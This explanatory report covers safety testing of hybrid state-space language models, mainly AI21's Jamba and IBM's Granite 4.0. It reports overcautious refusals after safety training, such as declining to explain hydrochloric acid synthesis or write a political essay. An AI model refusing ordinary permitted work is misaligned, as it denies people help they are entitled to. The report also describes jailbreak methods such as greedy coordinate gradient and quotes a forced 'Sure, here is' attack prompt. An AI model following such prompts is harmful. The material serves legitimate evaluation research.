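# Safety testing and disclosure for hybrid state-space language models

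## What hybrid models are and where their safety testing is reported

Hybrid language models combine two kinds of layers for handling earlier text. A few layers use attention, the mechanism behind the transformer, which keeps every earlier token (a word or a piece of one) available for lookup. The other layers are recurrent and compress everything read so far into a memory of fixed size. Most of these recurrent layers are state-space layers, of which Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 are the best known. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released the hybrid Jamba in March 2024. IBM, NVIDIA, Microsoft, the Chinese company MiniMax, the American start-up Zyphra and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi have also built hybrids. The main attraction of hybrids is that they need far less computer memory than a transformer to read very long documents.

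The safety tests that developers run on language models mostly come from work on transformers. Developers of hybrids can run these tests unchanged, adapt them or leave them out. If the tests depend on the transformer in some way, they might miss a failure that only a hybrid has. How likely that is depends on what the two kinds of layer do differently.

### Attention and recurrence

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one (the "softmax" step), and outputs the weighted average of the values. In matrix form, this is Y = softmax(QKᵀ)V. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. While generating text, the model must also store the keys and values of every earlier token in a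 key-value cache, which grows with each token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argue that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all.

A state-space layer does compress it, with two equations:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, y_t is the output, and h_t is the hidden state, a list of N numbers. At each token the layer scales down the old state using A_t, adds the new input weighted by B_t, and uses C_t to compute the output from the sum. It then discards h_{t−1}. The designers fix N before training, so the layer holds N numbers for each input channel whether it has processed ten tokens or two hundred thousand.

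Mamba added the subscripts on A, B and C. Earlier state-space models applied the same three matrices at every step, so they had no way to favour one token over another. Gu and Dao show the problem with selective copying, a toy task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. Fixed matrices can do this when the spacing between those tokens is constant, because timing alone is enough, but they fail when the spacing is random. Gu and Dao therefore computed the layer's parameters from the current input, so that the layer can retain one token and let another fade.

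About half a year later, in *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) reduced A_t to a single number a_t between 0 and 1 for Mamba-2. This makes the fading easy to see. Unrolling the recurrence shows that token j contributes (C_i · B_j) x_j to the output at a later token i, multiplied by every factor a from j+1 up to i. If each factor is 0.99, about 37% of the contribution is left after a hundred tokens and about 0.004% after a thousand. If the factors stay at 1, the contribution does not fade, but it is still mixed into the same N numbers as everything the layer has added since.

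Without the fading factors, that expression is linear attention, which is attention with the softmax removed. C acts as the query, B as the key and x as the value. Without the softmax, the multiplication can be reordered as (QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV), where KᵀV is a matrix whose size does not depend on the length of the text. The layer adds to this matrix at every token. Gu and Dao describe linear attention as a degenerate case of a linear state-space model. MiniMax-01 is therefore a hybrid in the same sense as Jamba, with linear attention in place of Mamba.

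A fixed-size state cannot keep every earlier token as a separate entry. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Hybrid attention*, points out that the remaining attention layers make up for this by giving the model direct access to their cached tokens, but do not undo the compression in the recurrent layers between them. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024), in *Jamba*, tested a model with only four attention layers by hiding a simple statement in contexts of up to 256,000 tokens, and the model retrieved it very reliably. For Jamba's successor, AI21's Jamba Team (2024), in *Jamba-1.5*, compared Mamba-1 with Mamba-2 and found that Mamba-1 worked better alongside attention. They guess that Mamba-2's larger state matters less when attention layers can pool information from the whole context.

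Safe behaviour often depends on earlier text, such as an operator's instruction at the start of a long conversation not to give medical dosages. Every layer of a transformer can attend to that instruction directly, but only a few layers of a hybrid can, and the others have only whatever trace of it remains in the state. This does not necessarily make hybrids less safe, because those few layers may well be enough.

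### The memory saving, worked through

Jamba-1.5-Large has nine blocks of eight layers. One layer in each block is an attention layer and seven are Mamba layers, which makes 9 attention layers out of 72. Each attention layer stores keys and values for 8 heads (parallel copies of the attention computation), and each head has 128 dimensions, since the model's width of 8,192 is divided among 64 query heads. Every number takes 2 bytes. For a context of 262,144 tokens, the cache needs:

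9 layers × 8 heads × 128 dimensions × 2 (keys and values) × 2 bytes × 262,144 tokens ≈ 9.66 billion bytes

That is 9 GB, counting a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B is a pure transformer with 80 attention layers, and every other factor in the sum is the same:

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 × 262,144 ≈ 85.9 billion bytes, or 80 GB

Both results match the figures in *Jamba-1.5*. The difference comes entirely from the number of attention layers, and Jamba-1.5-Large is much the larger model, with 398 billion parameters against 70 billion. At Mamba's usual settings (16 numbers for each of 16,384 channels), the states of its 63 Mamba layers add only about 32 MB in total, regardless of text length.

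### The families

The table lists the hybrid models whose safety record this report examines. Several are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives both active and total parameter counts.

| Family | Developer | Release | Parameters | Recurrent layer | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs | March 2024 | 52B (12B active) | Mamba | 4 of 32 |
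| Jamba-1.5-Large | AI21 Labs | August 2024 | 398B (94B active) | Mamba | 9 of 72 |
| Zamba | Zyphra | April 2024 | 7B | Mamba | One shared block, reused every six Mamba layers |
| Samba | Microsoft | June 2024 | Up to 3.8B | Mamba | Half, each limited to a sliding window |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax | January 2025 | 456B (46B active) | Linear attention | 10 of 80 |
| Falcon-H1 | TII | May 2025 | 0.5B to 34B | Mamba-2 | Attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every layer |
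| Granite 4.0 (hybrid versions) | IBM | October 2025 | 3B to 32B (9B active) | Mamba-2 | 4 of 40 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | December 2025 | 30B (3B active) | Mamba-2 | 6 of 29 |

The last column depends on how layers are counted. AI21 counts an attention or Mamba module and the feed-forward network after it as one layer. NVIDIA counts them separately, so Nemotron 3 Nano officially has 52 layers: 23 Mamba-2, 23 expert and 6 attention. Only the 29 Mamba-2 and attention layers pass information between tokens. Attention makes up 21% of those 29 layers but under 12% of all 52. The larger Nemotron 3 Super has 48 layers that pass information between tokens, of which 8 are attention. NVIDIA kept the 52-layer depth for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which came out on August 11, 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026).

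*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) explains that designers can mix attention and state-space mechanisms between layers or inside a single layer. TII mixed them inside layers in Falcon-H1, so the share of layers that use attention is not a meaningful measure for that model. Samba is also unusual because its attention layers cover only a limited span of recent text, and the model retains older text only in compressed form.

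Later models that mix attention with linear recurrence include Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, Ant Group's Ling 2.5, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo Hybrid and, since July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Kimi, Moonshot's model brand, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and the same type of recurrent layer as Kimi Linear. How to classify hybrids is partly a matter of taste. Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, thinks of Granite 4.0 and Nemotron Nano 2 as state-space models with transformer parts, and of Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with state-space parts, but grants that all four could go in one category.

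Closed models may also belong on the list. The Interconnects newsletter post *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* explicitly guesses that there is about a 50% chance that one of the three leading closed models is recurrent. Outsiders cannot check this because the developers do not publish their architectures in detail.

### Three kinds of safety test

"Safety testing" covers at least three activities, and a developer can do one of them thoroughly and the others not at all.

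A content-safety benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule to measure harmful, toxic or biased output. In RealToxicityPrompts, for example, which AI21 ran on Jamba-1.5, the model completes a sentence opening taken from the web, and an automatic classifier rates how toxic the continuation is. Such benchmarks are cheap to run, and their results are easy to compare across models. Because the prompts are fixed, a model can score well and still respond badly to requests the benchmark doesn't include.

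In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave and adapt their approach to its responses. A widely used automated method is greedy coordinate gradient, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. The program adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and calculates which substitutions in that string would make a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is", more probable. It makes one of those substitutions and repeats, often hundreds of times. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

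Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They measure this even if the model would normally refuse, because an attacker may find a way around the refusal. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that before Moonshot AI published the model's weights, an independent British test found its cyber capabilities far behind those of the leading models. Tests like this are separate from toxicity tests, which measure things like how often a model produces insults, and the results of one can't be inferred from the other.

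### What "transformer-calibrated" means

A test is transformer-calibrated if its makers developed and validated its prompts, attacks, grader or pass mark on pure transformers. Most safety tests in common use are transformer-calibrated because nearly all large language models were transformers when researchers wrote the tests. This isn't a defect in itself, and much of a typical test carries over to hybrid models.

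For a plain harmful question, such as a one-line request for bomb-making instructions, the grader looks only at the text, so a hybrid that gives usable instructions fails regardless of its architecture. It is a little less certain that architecture is irrelevant when prompts run to tens of thousands of tokens, because the recurrent layers then have to compress most of what the test depends on.

Attacks optimised on one model's internals are harder to interpret when they are reused on another model. Greedy coordinate gradient, for example, finds attack strings using the gradients of a particular model. If few of the strings it found on a transformer succeed on a hybrid, the hybrid may be robust, or the strings may not fit it. A tester could tell which by running the optimisation again on the hybrid. Even that would search only for weaknesses that the prompt can reach by this method, and researchers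 have already built attacks aimed at the hidden state.

Pass marks can also be based on transformer results without anyone noticing. AI21's team judged Jamba-1.5's safety results by how similar they were to those reported for other models, all of them transformers. This comparison is sensible for toxicity, where a score means the same thing for any model. It would be a poor way to judge an attack success rate if the attacks had been tuned to the transformers and not to the hybrid.

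The software used to run a hybrid can also affect its test results. Olmo Hybrid, from March 2026, is about the same size as the transformer Olmo 3 7B and shares its developer and training recipe, so the two differ mainly in architecture. According to Interconnects, the post-trained hybrid's benchmark scores dropped steeply unless the evaluators switched off two optimisations in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. They also stored the recurrent state at higher numerical precision to keep it stable. These benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but safety benchmarks run on the same software, so a tester who kept the default settings could end up grading numerical errors.

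The Olmo team also reused its transformer recipe for post-training, the stage that turns a base model (pre-trained only) into an instruct model that follows instructions. The hybrid did better on knowledge and worse on extended reasoning. The team's best guess is that the hybrid learns differently from the same training data. If so, training examples that teach refusals might also affect a hybrid differently, though these scores aren't enough to tell. Raschka's warning about comparisons applies here too. Models differ in training data, expert design, numerical precision and optimised code, so nobody can attribute a result to the hybrid design alone without a matched comparison.

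### Where developers publish their tests

Most disclosures appear in one of three places. The technical report, usually published around the model's release, covers architecture, training and benchmark scores. The model card, a short document published with the weights, describes the model's use, training, tests and limits. The company's website has the rest, such as policies, press releases and accounts of red-teaming. A fact may appear in only one of them. Some companies also file reports elsewhere. For example, AI21's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), on an OECD website, has a section on how the company identifies and evaluates risks.

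The broadest outside check is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Companies earn points for disclosure, whether the results they publish are good or bad.

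The team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship model, and seven did. The team used an AI agent to help compile reports for six others from public documents. Two team members then independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond, and many corrected or extended their disclosures, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

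The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rounds to 41. The real decline is smaller than these averages suggest, because both the test and the set of companies changed. The team made the test stricter, with 55 of the 100 indicators new and only 9 unchanged. Four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, and without them the 2025 average is about 49. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years went down, including Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37.

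Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four (AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Two of the four, AI21 and IBM, make hybrids. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists Jamba-1.6 for AI21, a hybrid from March 2025, but Granite 3.3 for IBM, a transformer that came before the hybrid Granite 4.0. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the Index's history, therefore does not apply to its hybrids. NVIDIA and Microsoft declined to take part, and MiniMax, TII and Zyphra are not among the 13. AI21 is therefore the only developer in the table above with a 2025 score for a hybrid.

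### Four possible findings

For any standard safety test and any hybrid, the published record supports one of four findings:

- **Run:** the developer used the standard test unchanged.
- **Adapted:** the developer changed the test to suit the architecture, for instance by optimising an attack afresh on the hybrid.
- **Skipped:** the developer stated that it did not use the test.
- **Undisclosed:** the developer did not mention the test.

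Describing safety testing as "skipped" requires a statement from the developer that it was not done, and developers seldom have a reason to make one. The closest statement in the early Jamba documents is about training, not testing. Lieber and colleagues warned that the first Jamba was a base model without alignment training or moderation mechanisms, and that it should not be released to users without further work.

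Most gaps in the record are therefore "undisclosed", which does not mean the developer ran no tests. In 2024, when the Index first asked companies to fill in reports, they disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For example, Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) includes a new disclosure that the training data for the company's older model, Jurassic-2, was 1.2 trillion tokens. Companies can also stop disclosing information they once shared. AI21 published its training compute in 2024 but left it out in 2025.

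Searchers also miss published information. Wan and colleagues compared their own searches of public documents with those of their AI agent. The agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company on average, and the human team found information that the agent had missed on 8. The team members were specialists who worked through a fixed list of questions over several weeks. Some information that a small hybrid developer appears not to have disclosed may therefore be public but not yet found.

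Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that results on responsible-AI benchmarks are rare even for frontier models. A missing safety score for Zamba or Samba may therefore reflect an industry-wide tendency not to report such results, and does not show that the hybrid architecture was the reason.

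## Jamba: AI21's benchmarks, code of conduct and outside red-teaming

The first Jamba was a base model without safety training, so there was little point in testing its refusals, and AI21 reported no such test. AI21 told developers on the model card to add their own guardrails.

The only score with some bearing on safety was 46.4 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Mixtral, a transformer of similar size, scored 46.8, and the larger Llama-2 70B scored 44.9. Lieber and colleagues listed TruthfulQA with their academic benchmarks, next to tests of knowledge and mathematics, but AI21 called it a safety evaluation for the next Jamba model.

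The model card also includes a warning for testers that every prompt must begin with a special start-of-text marker, which some evaluation programs leave out by default. Someone who runs a standard test on Jamba with the default settings may therefore be testing it on incorrectly formatted prompts. Many transformers expect such a marker too, so the problem isn't specific to hybrids.

Lieber and colleagues published the weights under a permissive licence because they thought the new architecture needed further study. They also planned to release checkpoints from their experiments with different mixes of attention and Mamba layers, at up to 7 billion parameters. If those models share their training data, they differ mainly in their layer mix, and outsiders could use them to check whether the mix affects toxicity, though the models would need further training before their refusals could be compared.

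### Two benchmarks for Jamba-1.5

AI21 trained Jamba-1.5 to follow instructions and released it in August 2024 in two sizes, Mini and Large. In *Jamba-1.5*, the team reported two safety benchmarks and set them beside the scores of four transformers:

| Benchmark | Jamba-1.5-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Jamba-1.5-Large | Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral-Large-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity (lower is better) | 8.1 | not given | 8.2 | 6.7 | not given | not given |
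| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 54.1 | 51.5 | 50.2 | 58.3 | 60.7 | 50.4 |

RealToxicity is short for RealToxicityPrompts, and the score is the average toxicity of the model's continuations. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The team's view that Jamba's toxicity scores are much like other models' rests on one comparison, between Mini and Gemma-2-9B. There is no score to compare with Large's 6.7.

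Neither benchmark tests resistance to attack. Both use fixed prompts that nobody rewrites after a refusal. RealToxicity contains no requests for anything dangerous. TruthfulQA's questions are meant to mislead, but they test for factual errors. A model that refused nothing could do well on both. The prompts are also only about a sentence long, so Jamba's Mamba layers have almost nothing to compress.

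The Jamba-1.5 paper does not make clear how AI21 trained the model to behave safely. AI21 describes fine-tuning on conversations, particular skills and long documents, and gives four examples of the data it generated, none of them for safety: questions about tables, questions about documents, calls to software tools, and drafting tasks with constraints that a program can check. It also notes that most available post-training examples are short, so training on them can erode what the model has learned about handling long texts. This difficulty would apply to safety training as well.

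The model card, AI21's *Jamba-1.5 models*, repeats the two scores under the heading "Safety Benchmarks". It lists five limitations: inaccuracy, inconsistency, a Western and English bias, poor explainability and out-of-date knowledge. AI21 attributes these to neural networks in general and mentions none that come from the hybrid design.

According to AI21's listing in Microsoft's model catalogue, a separate Microsoft classifier screens prompts and answers by default when people use Jamba through GitHub Models. Anyone who downloads the weights has to arrange their own filter.

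### Sixty tenets and 60,000 attack prompts

AI21's most detailed safety work on Jamba-1.5 is a list of 60 behavioural rules, which it calls tenets, in its paper *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI*. AI21 based the rules on four of the OECD's five AI principles. It treated the fifth, accountability, as a duty of the company, not the model.

Each tenet tells the model to reject requests for some kind of content, such as content that is racist, that suggests the model is conscious, or that presents it as a human doctor. AI21's researchers found that short rules about what to avoid worked best in training. (The printed list has only 59 rules. The other one, on illegal activity, turns up in the results.)

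The tenets read like rules for an office assistant, and some are very broad. One covers anything that "could be considered politically divisive", which would include much ordinary political writing. None mentions weapons or hacking, so a request for a nerve-agent recipe would have to fall under a general rule, such as those against unlawful content or threats to humans.

To test the rules, AI21 hired Haize Labs, which sells automated red-teaming. Haize's researchers produced 1,000 attack prompts for each tenet, or 60,000 in all, according to *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, an AI21 developer's post on the OECD's website. A second language model then rated how badly each response broke the relevant tenet, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). The sample instructions that AI21 published give this second model the response and the tenet, but not the attack prompt.

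AI21's three worked examples all concern the tenet against claiming superiority over humans. The model answered a fill-in-the-blanks prompt in mangled internet slang by boasting of its superior knowledge, which scored 10. It answered a question in mock-Shakespearean English with a long, balanced account of what AI does better and worse than people, which scored 5. Its refusal of a request for ways to manipulate people scored 1.

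AI21 then used the results in training, reinforcing responses that complied with the tenets. Human reviewers checked the other responses before AI21 used them as negative examples in the next round. AI21 monitored the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, throughout and accepted somewhat worse behaviour on some tenets to keep that score up. The target average was 6 for the trained model and 5 with a system message, a standing instruction placed before every prompt.

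| OECD principle | Tenets | Mini | Mini with system message | Large | Large with system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | 20 | 5.571 | 5.143 | 6.134 | 5.122 |
| Human-centred values and fairness | 16 | 5.318 | 4.920 | 5.693 | 4.916 |
| Transparency and explainability | 9 | 5.951 | 5.676 | 6.152 | 5.671 |
| Robustness, security and safety | 15 | 5.123 | 4.767 | 5.682 | 4.771 |
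| All | 60 | 5.449 | 5.070 | 5.906 | 5.062 |

Both models beat the target of 6 and narrowly missed the target of 5. Large behaved worse than Mini without the system message and about the same with it. Averages for single tenets range from about 2 to about 8, so the models did worse on some tenets than the overall figures suggest.

An average on this scale can't be converted into an attack success rate. The average would be 5 if every response scored 5, but also if about 44% of the attacks produced the worst score, 10, and the rest produced a 1. AI21 hasn't published the distribution, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

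*Trustworthy AI for the enterprise* gives the scale as 0 to 10 and describes rounds of testing that continued until no response scored above 5. The models in the table can't have met that limit, because their average scores are above 5.

AI21 trained on the models' responses to the attack prompts and then reported results on the same 60,000 prompts. It did not mention holding any back for testing, so new attacks might succeed more often than the scores suggest. AI21 also published no scores for other models on these prompts, so the results can't show whether Jamba is easier or harder to attack than a transformer.

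AI21 doesn't describe adapting the testing to the architecture, though Haize Labs might have been able to do so. According to its blog, Haize Labs had by then published a method for multi-turn attacks, a much faster version of greedy coordinate gradient, and joint work on red-teaming through a model's internal activations. But the attack prompts that AI21 published are readable sentences in odd styles, and AI21 doesn't mention gradients or the hidden state in its accounts of the project. Haize Labs dated its own announcement December 9, 2024, more than three months after the models came out.

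The Code of Conduct mentions the hybrid design once. AI21 writes that the architecture's very low latency, along with the long context window and good instruction-following, makes system messages a practical way to control Jamba. This is a point about convenience, because a hybrid can process a page of rules with every request with little added delay. It doesn't establish whether Jamba still follows those rules 200,000 tokens later, which the compression in the Mamba layers could affect. Jamba-1.5-Large does very well at retrieving information from texts of that length, which is encouraging, but retrieving a fact on request doesn't show that the model will obey a rule nobody has repeated. The printed attack prompts are all short, so they don't test this either.

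The scores with a system message also depend on the customer adding the message, because AI21 publishes it as an example and doesn't apply it by default. A company that downloads Jamba-1.5-Large and runs it without a system message gets the model that averaged 5.906.

### Jamba 1.5a: preference training by Enkrypt AI

In April 2025 AI21 published a safer version of Mini, called Jamba 1.5a. In *Jamba 1.5a*, Shanen Boettcher (2025), AI21's chief AI policy officer, describes it as an experiment in whether an outside company, Enkrypt AI, could improve the model's behaviour using only the public weights. Enkrypt AI sells safety testing and training for language models.

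Enkrypt first red-teamed Mini to find its weak points, then used its data generator, SAGE, to write training examples aimed at them. This produced 690 prompts specific to Jamba, which Enkrypt added to a general set of more than 50,000. Each Jamba-specific prompt has an accepted response and a rejected one. One prompt asks for methods of spreading hatred against particular communities and tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The rejected response begins that way, while the accepted response is a stock apology that names the forbidden category and invites a different question.

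Enkrypt trained on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). In its standard form, DPO adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair:

−log σ( β [ log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)) ] )

Here x is the prompt, a is the accepted response and r is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model in training stays to the original. The quantity shrinks as a becomes more likely relative to r than it was under the original model.

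DPO's formula uses only the probabilities of whole responses. A hybrid provides these just as a transformer does, so Enkrypt could use DPO on Jamba without adapting the method. Enkrypt AI's *Advancing AI Safety* (2025) says that SAGE works with any model. The 690 prompts were tailored to Jamba's observed behaviour, but neither company describes tailoring anything to the model's architecture.

Enkrypt then measured the results with five tests. Lower scores are better, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

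| Model | Harmful tests | Bias | CBRN | Toxicity | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.67 | 87.86 | 14 | 13.64 | 78.67 |
| Jamba 1.5a | 14.44 | 81.65 | 10.33 | 2.73 | 49.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.44 | 86.3 | 8 | 2 | 24.44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.78 | 87.08 | 7.33 | 0.55 | 46.67 |
| Mistral Small | 60.56 | 85.79 | 11.83 | 5.45 | 79.11 |
| Aya 23 8B | 58.89 | 90.44 | 9.17 | 13.36 | 80.44 |

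The training cut the scores for harmful tests and toxicity by more than three-quarters, but insecure code by only 37%, CBRN by 26% and bias by 7%. On CBRN, arguably the most serious category, the original Mini was the worst of the six models, and after the training it was still worse than three of the four outside models. These scores reflect how often dangerous material comes up in the model's answers, not whether the material would help anyone build a weapon.

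Before the extra training, Mini did about as badly on harmfulness tests as Mistral Small and Aya, two models from other developers. This is only weak evidence that Mini's hybrid design didn't make it unusually compliant, because the models differ in many ways besides architecture.

Jamba 1.5a rose from 80th to 11th of more than 125 models on Enkrypt's safety leaderboard, and Boettcher presents it as better than GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. But Claude 3 Haiku ranked 21st even though it did better than Jamba 1.5a on four of the five tests, all except bias. Enkrypt's overall risk scores must therefore weight bias heavily or include other results, and Boettcher doesn't give the formula.

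Enkrypt wrote the training data, carried out the training, ran the tests before and after, and owns the leaderboard. It was also selling the service that the results advertise. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and a drop from 61.67 to 14.44 is too large to dismiss as noise. However, Enkrypt AI's *Advancing safety & alignment for the Jamba model family* describes four rounds of training. After each round, the company retested the model on its set of attacks and extended the training data to cover any new failures, with 126 kinds of failure in all. If the final scores come from the same set of attacks, Enkrypt trained the model partly to pass its own test. Since the aligned weights are public, an outside group could find out whether the improvement holds on new prompts.

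#### The cost in refusals

Boettcher also measured how the training affected the model's usefulness, using Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests with another language model as judge. It isn't designed as a safety test. The original Mini wholly or partly refused 15 of the requests (3%), and Jamba 1.5a refused 51 (10.2%). Outright refusals rose from 4 to 13. In the partial refusals, the model gave a general answer with a disclaimer.

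Some of the new refusals are easy to defend, such as refusing to show how one user could steal another's password on a Linux server. Others look like mistakes. Jamba 1.5a refused to explain how to make hydrochloric acid, which is standard chemistry, and to write a persuasive piece on inconsistencies in the US Republican Party's positions on abortion and welfare. Boettcher presents all of these refusals as deliberate and safe. Refusing the political request fits the tenet against divisive content, but many customers would consider it a fault.

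After safety training, Mini's score on Arena-Hard fell from 43.4 to 42.9, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 44.67 to 44.86. These changes are too small to mean much. The *Jamba-1.5* paper reports an Arena-Hard score of 46.1 for the same original model, so two measurements of that model differ by 2.7 points, about five times the drop after safety training.

Boettcher reports no long-context test for Jamba 1.5a. Reading long documents is Jamba's main selling point, and AI21 had pointed out that training on short examples can weaken this ability. So the published results don't show whether the safety training damaged it, or whether, after that training, the model still refuses a harmful request that comes at the end of a long document.

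### Jamba 1.6: AI21's answers to the Index

AI21 released Jamba 1.6 on March 6, 2025, a few weeks before the paper on 1.5a. The press release promoted the model for security, among other things, which mostly meant that customers could run it on their own servers and keep their data private (AI21, 2025). The safety drawback is that AI21 can't see what people do with a model that runs on someone else's machines.

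Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* is the main public source on Jamba's safety. It contains AI21's answers to the 100 questions of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, along with the scorers' decisions. The points add up to 66 out of 100.

AI21 listed seven risks it tests for: bias, insecure code, CBRN, toxicity, harmful tests, misinformation and the exposure of personal information. The first five are the columns of Enkrypt's table. AI21 linked to Enkrypt's leaderboard as evidence of testing, and the scorers accepted it because it covers most of the listed risks. AI21's answers include no safety scores for Jamba 1.6.

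AI21 named Haize Labs and Enkrypt as its outside evaluators and described both relationships as "paid consulting engagements". It didn't disclose the terms, such as who controlled the publication of results, so the scorers denied it the point for evaluation before release. They also denied it the points for reproducibility because outsiders can't get the prompts and code needed to repeat the tests.

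Stanford CRFM also gave AI21 no point for showing whether its safety training worked. Asked for results before and after training, AI21 answered that the "same process applies to 1.6" and linked to the paper on 1.5a. CRFM did not accept those results because they belong to an older model. That seems right, since Enkrypt had aimed its 690 prompts at weaknesses in Jamba-1.5-Mini, and a new round of training could remove some of them and create others.

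AI21 did get the point for risk thresholds, based on the target scores in its Code of Conduct. This was generous, because the question is about what would lead a developer to block, delay or change a release. AI21 told the Index that it keeps training a model until it meets its safety, quality and performance metrics, and that executives then sign off. But the published averages for Jamba-1.5 are slightly above the target of 5, and AI21 doesn't say whether that had any consequence.

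AI21 received several of the 66 points for acknowledging what it lacks. It has no bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws), no formal policy for reporting vulnerabilities, no promise of legal protection for researchers who test its models in good faith, and no whistleblower policy. It does invite researchers to write to a safety address and commits to acknowledging reports of security incidents and misuse within 72 hours.

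The answers are a weaker source than a technical report. AI21 gave the model's date as August 22, 2024, which is the date of Jamba-1.5. Its description of how it enforces its usage policy matches the Index's sample answer word for word. The description could still be true, but it contains nothing specific to AI21.

Two weeks after launching Jamba 1.6, AI21 filed its report under the G7's Hiroshima process. In addition to RealToxicity and TruthfulQA, it named a third public benchmark, ToxiGen, which tests for hateful statements about minority groups. It also cited "thousands" of attack prompts for each tenet, while the Code of Conduct gives the number as one thousand. The report contains no scores, and it mentions the hybrid architecture only as a contribution to open research.

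### Findings by release

AI21 has since released Jamba 1.7, Jamba Reasoning 3B and Jamba2. The *Jamba 2* entry in the directory There's AI For That dates the model to February 2026 and lists versions with 3 billion and 52 billion parameters. None of the safety documents above covers these releases, though their model cards may contain safety scores. Researchers working independently of AI21 have also attacked Jamba-1.7-Mini.

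| Release | Safety tests reported | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba (March 2024) | TruthfulQA, as an academic benchmark | Run; toxicity tests and red-teaming undisclosed |
| Jamba-1.5 (August 2024) | RealToxicity, TruthfulQA and 60,000 attack prompts | Run |
| Jamba 1.6 (March 2025) | Enkrypt AI's leaderboard tests | Run, on AI21's word; effect of safety training undisclosed |
| Jamba 1.5a (April 2025) | Enkrypt AI's five tests | Run |
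| Jamba 1.7, Jamba Reasoning 3B, Jamba2 | Not covered by these documents | No finding |

Neither AI21 nor its contractors describe changing any test because of the Mamba layers. The attack prompts were new, but they were written to fit the tenets and would have worked just as well on a transformer. AI21 disclosed no dangerous-capability tests for any release from the first Jamba to 1.6. In these documents, AI21 connects the architecture with safety only once, when it says that low latency means system messages add little delay.

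## Granite 4.0: IBM's safety scores for hybrids and a transformer of the same size

AI21 published no transformer version of Jamba, so Jamba's scores can't show what difference the Mamba layers made. IBM's Granite 4.0 family, released in October 2025, allows a better comparison because it included three hybrids (H-Micro, H-Tiny and H-Small) and an ordinary transformer, Micro. Micro and H-Micro both have about 3 billion parameters, and IBM published safety scores for all four models.

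IBM released Micro for customers whose software can't yet run hybrids well, not as a scientific control. But IBM's Soule and Bergmann state in *IBM Granite 4.0* that all the models were trained on samples from the same collection of 22 trillion tokens, with the same pre-training methods, post-training and chat template. Micro, a transformer, and H-Micro, a hybrid of about the same size, are therefore a matched pair.

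Micro and H-Micro aren't perfectly matched. Micro has 40 attention layers, while H-Micro has 4 attention layers and 36 Mamba-2 layers. H-Micro is also narrower, representing each token with 2,048 numbers instead of Micro's 2,560. It has no positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in the text, because IBM found that Mamba layers keep track of order without it. A difference in safety between the two models could come from any of these changes.

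Soule and Bergmann write in *IBM Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview* that IBM took much of Granite 4.0's design from Bamba, an experimental hybrid it developed with Gu and Dao.

### SALAD-Bench and AttaQ

IBM reports two content-safety benchmarks for Granite 4.0. Lijun Li and colleagues published the first, SALAD-Bench, in 2024. Its basic set has about 21,000 harmful questions in 66 categories, and a smaller set has 5,000 questions rewritten with jailbreak techniques. Li's team trained a grading model, MD-Judge, to label each answer safe or unsafe. The score is the percentage of safe answers.

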